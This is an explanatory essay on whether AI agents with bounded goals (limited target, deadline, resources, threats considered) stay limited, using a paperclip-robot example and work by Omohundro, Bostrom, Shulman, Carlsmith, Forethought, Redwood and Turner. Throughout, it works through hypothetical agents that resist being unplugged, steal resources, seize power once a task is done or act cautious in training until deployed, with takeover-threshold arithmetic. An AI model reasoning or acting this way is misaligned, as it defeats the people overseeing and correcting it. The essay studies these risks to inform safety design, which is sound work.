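# Bounded AI goals: can an agent limited in time, resources and threats considered stay limited?

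## What is a bounded goal, and what would it mean for it to expand?

A bounded goal is one that itself limits how much there is to achieve, how long the outcome matters, what resources may be used, or which threats are worth guarding against. "Make ten paperclips by noon tomorrow out of this coil of wire" is bounded, whereas "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not, because each additional paperclip, made anywhere and at any time, would further the goal.

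Some researchers who expect very capable AI systems hope to make them safe by giving them bounded goals, since a machine with a small job would seem to have little reason to do anything large. Others expect that even a small job would give a capable machine reasons to gather resources, stop people from switching it off and control whatever might interfere. This would be goal expansion, in which an agent with a bounded goal comes to seek more resources, time or control than its designers intended.

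Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, has the closest thing to an existing definition in its entry *Task (AI goal)*. The entry defines a "task" as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Such a goal must have a point past which more effort would not satisfy it any further, which a modest-sounding goal can lack.

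### How an agent chooses

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses its actions for their effects. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that all such systems face the same pressures, whether they run on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

The usual model attaches a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. That sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one.

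Suppose a workshop robot's utility is 1 if a tray holds at least ten paperclips at noon tomorrow and 0 otherwise. It can bend the wire fast, with a 10% chance that the wire snaps and leaves too little for ten clips, or slowly, with a 3% chance that the battery runs out before it finishes. The fast plan has an expected utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, and the slow plan has 0.97, so the robot chooses the slow plan. Saying that it "wants" ten paperclips is shorthand for this arithmetic and doesn't imply any feeling.

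Few real systems do such calculations explicitly, but Omohundro uses an argument from economics to justify reasoning about them as if they did. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and other people can take money from him on every lap. Omohundro thinks a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws, and end up close to an expected-utility maximiser. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more guarded, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. The model is best read as an idealisation, and arguments that rest on it are strongest for agents that come close to it.

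### Instrumental goals

A third plan is for the robot to take a battery that fits from a smoke alarm in the corridor and keep it as a spare. This lowers the chance of running flat from 3% to 1% and raises expected utility to 0.99. The robot's utility function doesn't include smoke alarms or the people asleep upstairs, so nothing in it counts against the theft. Getting the spare battery has become an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks only because it helps to achieve something else.

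The general claim goes back to Omohundro (2008), a conference paper called *The Basic AI Drives*. Its example is a chess-playing robot, chosen because it sounds harmless. Its thesis is that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which Omohundro means tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works the example through:

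- A future in which someone has unplugged the robot is a future without chess, so the robot has a reason to prevent the unplugging, and, if the person persists, to stop the person for good.
- Computing power makes for better chess and money buys chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
- If a programmer tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because a robot that also cared about checkers would play less chess.

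Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more careful. He argues that some things raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them is useful for nearly any human project.

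Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space would still have reason to harvest matter and energy from outside it. The extra resources would help it compute better uses for the volume and build sturdier defences around it. In this case, limiting what the agent cares about does not limit the resources it uses.

He also gives conditions under which the argument weakens. An agent may lose more than it gains by expanding if it has no easy way to acquire resources, or if it faces rivals of similar strength that expanded first. The reason to keep one's goals has exceptions too. An agent might change its goals to make a promise credible, or delete a part of them that isn't worth the storage it takes up. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals.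 It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, so the change need not be instrumentally irrational, even if the old goal then goes unachieved.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will in fact pursue it. The second claim needs further premises about what else the agent could do with its effort, what it would have to give up to acquire power, and what else it cares about. The smoke-alarm example supports the first claim, but it supports the second only for a robot that can leave the bench, knows what is in the alarm and cares only about clips.

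Two objections apply to an earlier step in the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces, complains that stories of power-hungry machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, even though being smart is not the same as wanting something. This objection does not fit Omohundro's robot, which has no desire for power and whose only goal is chess. Pinker also defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal, which is close to the premise that Omohundro needs.

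The other objection, in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), is better. It is that an algorithm for a particular problem has no use or meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess engine searches only over chess moves, so it can't consider robbing a bank. That seems right for chess engines. The objection applies much less to a system that can write programs, send messages or move about a building, because the corridor and its smoke alarm are already in that system's search space. Whether the objection holds therefore depends largely on how wide a range of actions the designers allow, whatever the goal is.

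### Four limits and one agent

People often call a goal "limited" without distinguishing between several kinds of limit. A limit on the target caps how much there is to achieve. A time limit sets a horizon, T, after which outcomes no longer count. A resource limit holds the agent to its initial resources, R0, meaning the matter, energy, money, computation and permissions it has when the task begins. A goal can have one of these limits without the others. An agent with a tiny target may keep using resources without end if it has no resource limit, and an agent with only one battery will have to stop when it runs out, even if its target is ambitious.

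*The advantage of not being open-ended* describes a hypothetical AI with a concrete resource limit. It has 10,000,000 processor cycles to improve first itself and then a chess program, and it must write a proposal for dividing them between the two tasks before it begins. Without such a budget, its designers would have to predict how much self-improvement it would choose, and past some point they could not make that prediction.

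Limits on the threats an agent considers get much less attention, and Arbital's definition doesn't include one. But an agent can use any amount of resources on defence, as Bostrom's guarded volume of space shows, and an imaginative agent can always think of another threat. The proposed remedy is a neglect threshold, τ. The agent treats any danger with a probability below τ as if it could not happen, and plans for dangers at or above τ as ordinary threats.

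An agent with all four limits, which may go by the name of the paperclip agent, looks like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

- Its utility is 1 if the tray holds at least ten paperclips at time T, and 0 otherwise. An eleventh clip adds nothing.
- T is noon tomorrow. Whatever happens to the clips, the workshop or the agent after noon leaves the score unchanged.
- R0 is one coil of wire, one battery, a bending tool, the agent's own computer and permission to use the bench.
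- τ is one in a million. A power cut overnight, which would leave the battery uncharged, has perhaps a 1% chance, so the agent plans for it. An alien invasion before noon falls below the threshold and drops out of the calculation.

On paper, this agent is about as unambitious as an agent can be. It also has little reason to survive past noon, when its goal lapses. According to an essay on the IEET's site, survival is useful to an AI until it has achieved its goal.

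### Three routes to expansion

The paperclip agent could still outgrow its limits, and it could do so by three quite different routes.

The agent might keep the same goal but pursue it by broader means. The theft from the smoke alarm is a small example. *Superintelligence 12* describes a large one, Bostrom's "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment for a goal that didn't seem to need it. Even the goal of making ten paperclips might lead to this, if the agent can always gain a little by becoming surer that there are ten.

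The agent might remove its own limits by changing itself or building a successor. Suppose a rule in its program forbids it to touch other batteries. The agent could delete the rule, or write a second program without the rule and give that program the job. Either change would remove the limit without altering the goal of making ten paperclips.

Or the goal might have been wrong from the start. Omohundro and Bostrom mostly discuss agents whose goals someone specified, but developers of current systems train them and hope that the right goal results. If training always gave higher scores for making more clips, the finished system might favour making as many as possible. Its goal would not have expanded, because it never had a limit. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion site to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current methods can produce an enormous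 variety of final goals, and that researchers have little ability to predict or shape which one results.

Evidence about one of these routes may be irrelevant to another. For example, a proof that an ideal ten-clip agent would leave the smoke alarm alone gives little information about a trained system that learned to value clips in general.

### Where the limit sits

Designers can impose the same limit in different places. Take the limit of one battery.

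They can make it a physical constraint by locking the workshop door. This works whatever the agent wants, for as long as the lock holds. But the agent still scores the corridor plan at 0.99, so the lock is only an obstacle. Omohundro warned in his talk that an intelligent system will treat barriers to something that serves its goals as "problems to solve".

They can make it a rule on permitted actions, by having the agent discard any plan that uses a second battery. But rules are unclear in borderline cases, such as whether the agent may charge the first battery from the wall or ask a passer-by for a spare. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), part of John Danaher's commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares this problem to that of drafting human laws, whose drafters never foresee every application. An agent may also obey the letter of a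 rule while defeating its purpose. Omohundro imagines a system with an engineered revulsion against altering its own code, which builds a proxy agent to run the altered code instead.

Designers can instead make the limit part of what the agent wants, so that a tray of clips made with a stolen battery scores 0. An agent like that has no reason to try the door. In *Limited AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) states the aim as "don't run the search", rather than letting the machine search for a way out and relying on the search to return the right answer. The difficulty is then specifying what counts as outside help, so that the agent's notion of it matches the designers'. They must also get this right throughout the system, because, as Yudkowsky notes, the pull towards greater power arises "in all sorts of places". Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency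 as far as possible, inside an agent whose main goal is properly limited.

### Domesticity

Bostrom distinguishes two broad strategies, capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which, as *Motivation selection method* explains, tries to influence what it wants to do. Most of the hope for bounded goals rests on a form of motivation selection called domesticity, which means giving an AI goals that restrict what it wants to affect. Bostrom's reasoning, as Danaher quotes it, is that nobody can say how a superintelligence should handle every trade-off in every situation, but somebody might manage to say how it should behave in one situation. The AI would therefore be motivated to act "on a small scale, within a narrow context". The standard example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 14* adds that domesticity could be combined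 with physical containment, so that the AI would be kept in a box and would also not want to leave.

*Task AGI* lists other advantages of an AI that carries out one limited order at a time. It can stop and ask its users what they meant, and it needs only enough power for the current task. Telling it how to cure cancer without killing the patients would be hard, but may be easier than giving it a complete account of right and wrong. Still, according to the entry, limiting the AI this way might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and users would face an ongoing temptation to misuse the AI.

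Danaher worries that even an oracle could want vast resources to make sure its answers are correct. In the 2014 notes published as *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked as an open problem whether there are better ways to specify "limited" goals, so that one could request ten paperclips without requesting that the whole universe go towards a slightly better chance of getting them. She wrote that short horizons and goals that need few resources should make large investments less worthwhile. Two weeks later, under the notes on domesticity, one reader was surprised that Bostrom thought it easier to domesticate an AI than to specify values directly, when the same book had explained how a request for exactly ten paperclips could end with computing machinery across the universe.

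## Does a limited target limit what the agent does?

Bostrom raised the worry that an agent with the goal of making ten paperclips could use up a universe. The worry concerns an agent whose only limit is its target, so for now the paperclip agent has no deadline, no fixed stock of wire and batteries, and no threshold below which it ignores a danger.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a programmer who gives an AI the goal of making a million paperclips and expects it to stop there (passage reproduced in Productivity Readers' 2020 notes on the book). Bostrom thinks the AI may well carry on, because a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal", so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected utility than stopping. He makes an exception for an AI with a special kind of motivation, or with a further goal that penalises plans whose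 effects spread too widely.

### The value of a recount

Suppose, for example, that the agent's utility is 1 if it makes exactly ten clips and 0 otherwise. After making them, it estimates a 0.99 probability that the tray holds ten. Counting them and correcting any mistake raises its probability of success to 0.999. A recount would raise that to 0.9999, so it would increase expected utility by 0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009.

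Counting the clips is useful only because the agent will bend another if it finds nine, or take one away if it finds eleven. If the agent suspects that its whole life is a hallucination, but could do nothing about it either way, it has no reason to act on that suspicion. Bostrom's argument depends on doubts that effort can reduce, but there will nearly always be some of those.

If each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the next one gains 0.00009 and the one after that 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that has no penalty for effort never stops recounting.

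So far the robot has only recounted clips at its bench. It starts to expand when more recounts of the same kind stop reducing its doubt. A camera that mistook a shadow for a clip will probably do so again, so the agent needs a better camera, then a second computer to check the memory of the first, then a guard on the door. Each addition removes less doubt than the last and uses more resources, but the agent gives no weight to the resources it uses. At its extreme, this process becomes what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

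Now suppose the agent loses 0.001 from its score for every recount. A recount would gain only 0.0009, so the agent stops at once. It would also reject any more ambitious action with at least as large a penalty, since only 0.001 of utility is left to gain. With a penalty of 0.0001, the agent would recount once and then stop, because the next recount would gain only 0.00009. With a penalty of 0.01, it wouldn't have counted even the first time, and one tray in a hundred would be wrong.

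A limited target does let an agent stop, then, if something else makes carrying on expensive. (A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, could stop at 0.999 without a cost, but it might just as well accept a much larger plan that also reaches the level.)

### What the cost has to measure

The effect of the 0.001 penalty depends heavily on what it applies to. If it applies to using the agent's own battery, a recount by somebody else's robot carries no penalty, so the agent has a reason to get hold of that robot. A reader commenting under *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting the energy an AI uses or the matter it moves, and added that the total "would (somehow) include all activity under its control". Most of the difficulty is in working out that total, which would have to cover programs the agent wrote, people it hired and machines it tricked into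 helping.

A fixed penalty per action doesn't work either, because the penalty has to grow with the size of what the agent does. Suppose every action carries a penalty of 0.0001. Taking over a data centre and using all of it to check the tray might count as a single action. If that raised the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.99999, the gain would be 0.00099, nearly ten times the penalty.

Penalizing the agent for everything the building consumes would be worse, because the agent could then improve its score by turning off the heating upstairs. The penalty should cover only what happens because of the agent. Working that out means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which is easy for a coil of wire but very hard for an email.

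Energy use is also a poor measure of danger, because an agent could disable its off-switch using almost none. To discourage that, the penalty would have to depend on how much the agent changes the world or its own power over it. Researchers call this an impact penalty, and Bostrom's exception requires one.

The agent will therefore stop only if every available way of reducing its remaining doubt would lower its utility by more than the reduced doubt would raise it. This condition is hard to meet, because a designer who penalizes ninety-nine ways of checking the tray but forgets the hundredth leaves the agent a reason to use that one.

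### Shulman's comparison

One reply to Bostrom, which doesn't need a perfect cost term, is that seizing resources is risky, since people may stop the attempt, and an agent with a small target has very little to gain from it. Shulman (2010) takes this approach in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, comparing what an AI expects from cooperating with what it would get from successful and failed aggression. An AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less worrying than a very powerful one because it is less likely to win and has less reason to try.

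The comparison takes one line of algebra. Let C be the agent's expected utility if it stays small and cooperates, S its utility if it seizes power successfully, F its utility if it tries and fails, and p the probability of success. Trying is better when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C,

which, as long as S is greater than F, is the same as

p > (C − F) / (S − F).

After its first count, the ten-clip agent has a 0.999 chance of success if it stays small. If it took over the world's resources, it could guard and check the tray well enough to raise that chance to 0.99999. If it tried to take over and failed, people would scrap the agent and its clips, and its chance would fall to 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the takeover works, is above 0.999 / 0.99999, or about 0.999, so an agent with a 99% chance of conquering the world would not try.

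By contrast, an agent whose utility is linear in resources always values twice the resources twice as much. If people offer it one unit for cooperating, and a successful seizure would bring it a million units while a failed one would bring nothing, it does better on average by attempting the seizure whenever its chance of success is above one in a million. The size of its target makes it almost impossible to deter, whereas an equally clever agent with a limited target, facing the same guards, would be almost impossible to tempt.

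Shulman therefore suggests that if nobody can build a reliably safe AI, developers might still reduce the danger by building one whose demands they can satisfy with few resources. They would also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what it gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

### When failure costs the agent nothing

The ten-clip agent declined to attempt a coup because it would lose the clips if it failed. After a failed coup, though, people would presumably shut the robot down, but they would have no particular reason to melt ten paperclips. If the clips stay on the tray, failure still gives the agent 0.999, the same as staying small. C − F is then zero, so any chance of success favours trying.

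The answer is very sensitive to what failure would cost, as the same formula shows:

| Agent | Staying small (C) | Seizure succeeds (S) | Seizure fails (F) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clips, lost on failure | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0 | about 99.9% |
| Ten clips, slightly at risk on failure | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.998 | about 50% |
| Ten clips, untouched on failure | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.999 | any |
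| Linear in resources | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% |

The agent's incentive to behave also changes over time. Before it has made any clips, a failed takeover would leave it with none, so it has a strong reason to behave. Once the tray is full and safe, it has nothing to lose. A patient agent would finish the job first and then try to take over the world, when people have already seen it behave well and may trust it more.

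A small penalty term closes this gap. The ten-clip agent can gain at most 0.00099 by seizing power, so a penalty of 0.001 for the attempt is enough to stop it. The same penalty would not stop the linear agent, which stands to gain 999,999 units. Limiting the target doesn't remove the reason to expand, but its main effect seems to be weakening that reason enough that a small penalty or risk can outweigh it.

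Shulman's comparison leaves out the steps the agent would have to take. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes them in a 2025 essay on when an AI would have reason to seek power, and he names each part of the comparison. "Non-rogue satisfaction" is how good the best cooperative option is for the AI, "ambition" is how much it values the power it would win, and "failure aversion" is how much it dislikes an attempt that fails. "Inhibition" is how much it dislikes the steps, such as lying or breaking into a computer.

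Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and take $10 million. She thinks her chances are about even, and if she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to a fugitive, how she feels about stealing and how much she fears prison. The fact that $10 million is useful for almost any purpose doesn't settle whether she will try. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI, himself included, have often taken the argument no further than that kind of fact.

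For the paperclip agent, inhibition would be a dislike of taking other people's batteries, whatever the effect on the clips. This dislike could deter the agent even when failure is harmless. But Carlsmith also explains why none of this may help against an AI so far ahead that it can take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and with so many routes, it can probably find one that none of its inhibitions rules out. It would then take over if it even slightly preferred the resulting world, as the ten-clip agent would if takeover raised its chance of reaching its target from 0.999 to 0.99999.

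Bostrom and Shulman therefore disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom's argument holds for an agent that is almost sure to win and gives up nothing by trying, while Shulman's holds for one that has a real chance of losing something it values. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could end up in the position Bostrom describes, especially if progress is fast, but he thinks people should try to prevent this and may well succeed.

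### How low the cap must be

An agent is risk-averse in resources if each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before, so it will take a smaller guaranteed amount over a gamble with a higher average. A goal is satiable if a finite amount of resources can fully achieve it. This is an extreme case of risk aversion, because extra units beyond that amount are worth nothing to the agent.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a short talk on joint work she credits mostly to Shulman, Salamon imagines a young AI in a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward (a lollipop on her slide). A rational AI with strange goals could still choose the reward if it is worth more than 80% as much to the AI as the universe.

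The way people choose makes this less absurd than it sounds. Salamon mentions a question from the judge Richard Posner, who asks whether you would prefer a guaranteed happy life or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Most people apparently take the happy life. Salamon would gamble, but she suspects that nearly everyone refuses once the chance is small enough.

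She then considers AIs that value copies of a particular genome, up to n copies. Suppose such an AI can have either a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of all of it. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough for n copies, so the AI takes it. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the gamble is worth a hundred billion times as much on average.

Both of these AIs have a limited target, but the second one's maximum is so high that it behaves like a conqueror. In Salamon's example, the AI begins to prefer force when it would need ten trillionths of the universe to be satisfied, ten times what people are offering. A limit alone therefore doesn't make a target safe. Safety depends on how far the target exceeds what people can provide, compared with the AI's chance of getting the rest by force.

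Salamon also argues that an extremely greedy AI might be cautious. If n is far larger than the universe could ever hold, the AI may bet everything on a tiny chance, say one in 10²⁰, that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more. It would then need physics experiments, and controlling a thousand times more of the universe wouldn't let it run a thousand times as many useful ones. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claims that most utility functions lead to risk aversion in resources, with only "a narrow class of exceptions". That is a bold claim to rest on such reasoning, because an AI betting everything on unknown physics might still want to take over every existing laboratory and build more.

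Salamon lists sensible limitations of the idea. People might break their promise, or society might become too unstable to keep it, so the AI can't treat the reward as certain. Small promises that people can keep quickly are more believable. A bargain also makes sense only with an AI of intermediate capability, because a weak AI doesn't need to be bribed and a very strong one has a better chance of escaping than of getting the reward. She calls the idea worth investigating but "not the scheme you'd want to count on".

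### Giving the agent something to lose

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill return to this idea and work out what such bargains would cost. They propose that companies train AIs to be risk-averse in money and computing power, and then pay them. The payments deal with the gap in Shulman's comparison, because an AI that expects a wage tomorrow loses it by rebelling today and failing, even if its paperclips are safe.

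They recommend the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious the AI is. The function starts at 0 and approaches 1, so no fortune is worth more than 1. Suppose α is 0.01, and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay it x dollars. Rebelling is worth at most 0.50. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.50 when x is about $394. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day. An AI with linear utility and the same chances would demand more than half the universe.

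The figure is so low because the AI cares much more about the chance of getting something than about the amount. If a rival promised it the whole universe, and the AI thought the rival had only a 50% chance of delivering, it would still choose the $394. The people paying the AI also don't need to measure its caution precisely, because even with an α ten thousand times smaller, the price would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think would still be a bargain for superintelligent labour.

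Too much caution causes a different problem. An AI that cared only about getting something, however little, would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. The smoke alarm theft is also small, close at hand and very likely to succeed. An agent with a tiny target has little reason to conquer the world, but it may still commit petty crimes to reach that target.

A cautious AI might also seize power to be safe. If it is paid to cooperate, it remains in a world that other people control, where much could go wrong for its paperclips, and taking control would remove some of that uncertainty. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this adds only a very small incentive, which slightly higher pay would outweigh. They worry more about a cautious AI that cares only about human welfare. Because it dreads the worst outcomes, it might refuse a useful order that slightly raises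 the risk of a terrible future, or even try to wipe out humanity to prevent a worse fate. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare.

They acknowledge that none of this works on an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs and use those AIs' work to make later ones safe.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from goals that training may already be producing by accident. For example, an AI might come to want high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could easily satisfy that desire by awarding the top score after every task, as long as they hadn't caught the AI undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. The essay compares the desire to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person.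 Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to provide one.

Redwood Research would experiment to find a reward that the AI values as highly as, say, a 99% chance of its favourite among the things developers can give at little expense. An AI that wanted only such things would leave its developers in charge unless its chance of taking over successfully exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that they would keep providing the reward. If it were 90% confident, the threshold would be about 89%. This is Shulman's threshold multiplied by the AI's trust in its developers, and it falls quickly if they get a reputation for tricking their AIs.

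Finding out what an AI wants may be harder than paying for it. The essay's author tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and got two responses. The model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task, in one response and declined to choose in the other. It generally denied having preferences. Two responses are weak evidence, and the model may have taken the question as an accusation, since a summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was a "reward-seeker".

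### One open-ended preference

The calculations so far assume that the agent has one goal, or several that are equally modest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the companion site to If Anyone Builds It, expect a superintelligent AI to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Some of these preferences would be open-ended, meaning that no finite amount of resources could satisfy them. They argue that the AI would prefer not to share the universe, because having all of it offers more for any open-ended preference. A natural reading is that one such preference is enough to make the AI want the whole universe, though they don't say so outright. The arithmetic can support this reading.

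The result changes if the ten-clip agent also values resources in general, at a millionth of a point per unit, without limit. Cooperation gives it one unit. A successful seizure gives it a billion units, worth 1,000 points, while a failed one gives it nothing and destroys the clips. The chance of success it needs to justify attempting a seizure falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The preference was too weak to notice when the agent had only one unit, but it accounts for nearly all the value of a successful seizure.

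The result depends on the faint preference being able to contribute unlimited utility. If it can instead contribute at most a tenth of the agent's total utility, and things that take few resources supply the other nine tenths, then a satisfied agent has 0.9 and winning everything would bring it to 1. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs at least a 90% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. Redwood Research discusses an AI with the same proportions, 90% satisfied with few resources and 10% ambitious, and warns that satisfying the larger part would leave the ambitious part in charge. But the essay adds that the satisfied part would still care a great deal about not getting caught. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people can detect what the AI is doing, because if they can't, nothing restrains the ambitious part.

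So Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is decisive against adding a modest goal to an AI and hoping it has no others, but weaker against limiting how the AI values resources overall. This is why Thornley and MacAskill insist on paying the AI in real money and computing power rather than points. An AI could be cautious about points while also wanting as many paperclips as possible. But resources can serve almost any goal, so if an AI is cautious about resources and understands what they can be used for, none of its goals can be unlimited.

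It is hard to train an AI to be truly cautious. An AI that already had an open-ended goal and understood its situation could make cautious choices in every test while it waited to be deployed. Forethought concedes that such an AI, if it had a real chance of taking over, would try to get through training this way, and would rebel if it succeeded and its developers deployed it. The hope is that caution is easy to reward correctly, because developers can calculate the right choice between two gambles, and that it is compatible with many different goals, so training is less likely to fail to produce it.

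It is also unclear whether an AI trained to be cautious when the stakes are low will stay cautious when they are high. Companies can afford to let an AI gamble for a few hundred dollars, but the choice that matters is whether it would gamble for control of the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small language model that researchers trained by several methods to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. Forethought describes early experiments of this kind as showing that the caution carries over to astronomically high stakes "substantially (though imperfectly)". This is encouraging, but the models were answering questions about enormous prizes they had no prospect of winning, and nobody can safely run the test on a model that could win one.

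## Does a short time horizon remove the reason to expand?

Expanding takes time, and an agent whose goal expires at noon tomorrow can't use resources that arrive the day after tomorrow. How well a deadline discourages expansion therefore depends on how long expanding takes compared with how long the agent has left.

To isolate the effect of the deadline, suppose the paperclip agent has no cap on its target and gets one point per clip. At its bench it makes one clip per step. It could instead spend d steps acquiring more machines, making no clips in the meantime, and then make m clips per step.

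### When expansion pays

If T steps remain, staying at the bench produces T clips and expanding produces m × (T − d). Expanding is better when

m × (T − d) > T,

which is the same as

T > md / (m − 1).

If the machines multiply output by 10 and take 100 steps to acquire, expanding produces more clips only when T is above 1,000/9, or about 111. With 110 steps left, the agent would make 100 clips by expanding and 110 by staying, so it stays. With 112 steps left, it would make 120 by expanding and 112 by staying, so it expands.

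An agent might have no deadline but care less about later clips, multiplying the value of each by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. Staying is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Expanding brings nothing for d steps and then m times the same stream, so it is worth γ^d × m/(1 − γ). It is better when

γ^d × m > 1.

With m = 10 and d = 100, γ must be above about 0.977.

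| Output multiplied by (m) | Steps without output (d) | Expands if T is above | Expands if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 100 | 111 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100.1 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, expansion takes a single step, so almost any agent that looks ahead at all will expand. An agent with two steps left would make ten clips by expanding, instead of two. A short horizon protects people only while expansion is slow, and a more capable agent will usually expand faster. Buying a factory takes months, but copying a program onto rented computers might take minutes.

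With a deadline, an expansion that takes longer than the time remaining is worthless however much it would multiply output, whereas with discounting, a large enough gain always justifies the delay. An agent with γ = 0.9 values a clip made 100 steps from now at less than 0.003% of one made now, but it would still wait 100 steps to expand if that multiplied its output by 38,000.

Even with a deadline of noon tomorrow, an agent with 24 hours left and m = 10 would gain by spending up to 21.6 hours on expansion. Restoring the cap of ten clips helps much more than moving the deadline forward by an hour or two, because an agent with that cap has little use for extra output. It would still gain by stealing the smoke-alarm battery, though, since that takes only two minutes.

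### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The calculation covers one kind of expansion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a general result about what agents with many different goals would do, and the discount factor matters there too.

They model the world as a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and an optimal agent collects as much discounted reward as possible. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

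POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

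A simple example shows why far-sightedness matters. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, where it can stay as long as it likes. Each of the five places has a random reward. With γ = 0, the agent compares only shutdown and the corridor, so it chooses shutdown for half of all goals. With γ close to 1, the corridor's reward barely matters, and the agent chooses shutdown only when shutdown has a higher reward than every room. That happens for a quarter of goals with three rooms, and for one in a hundred with 99 rooms.

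Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result. One holds at every discount factor γ. If one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another action would, and perhaps more, then the first action is optimal for at least as many goals as the second. (Goals are counted here as the ways to reshuffle a given set of rewards among the states.) But the options have to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments satisfy this. The other result applies to many more environments, including Pac-Man, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such agents tend to avoid being shut down. The further claim that agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

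Short-sighted agents may still be unsafe. The theorems give conditions under which agents will tend to keep their options open, but an agent that doesn't meet those conditions may also keep its options open, as the case of one-step expansion shows.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems also fall well short of showing that far-sighted agents are dangerous. An argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and proving that agents tend to keep their options open establishes much less than that.

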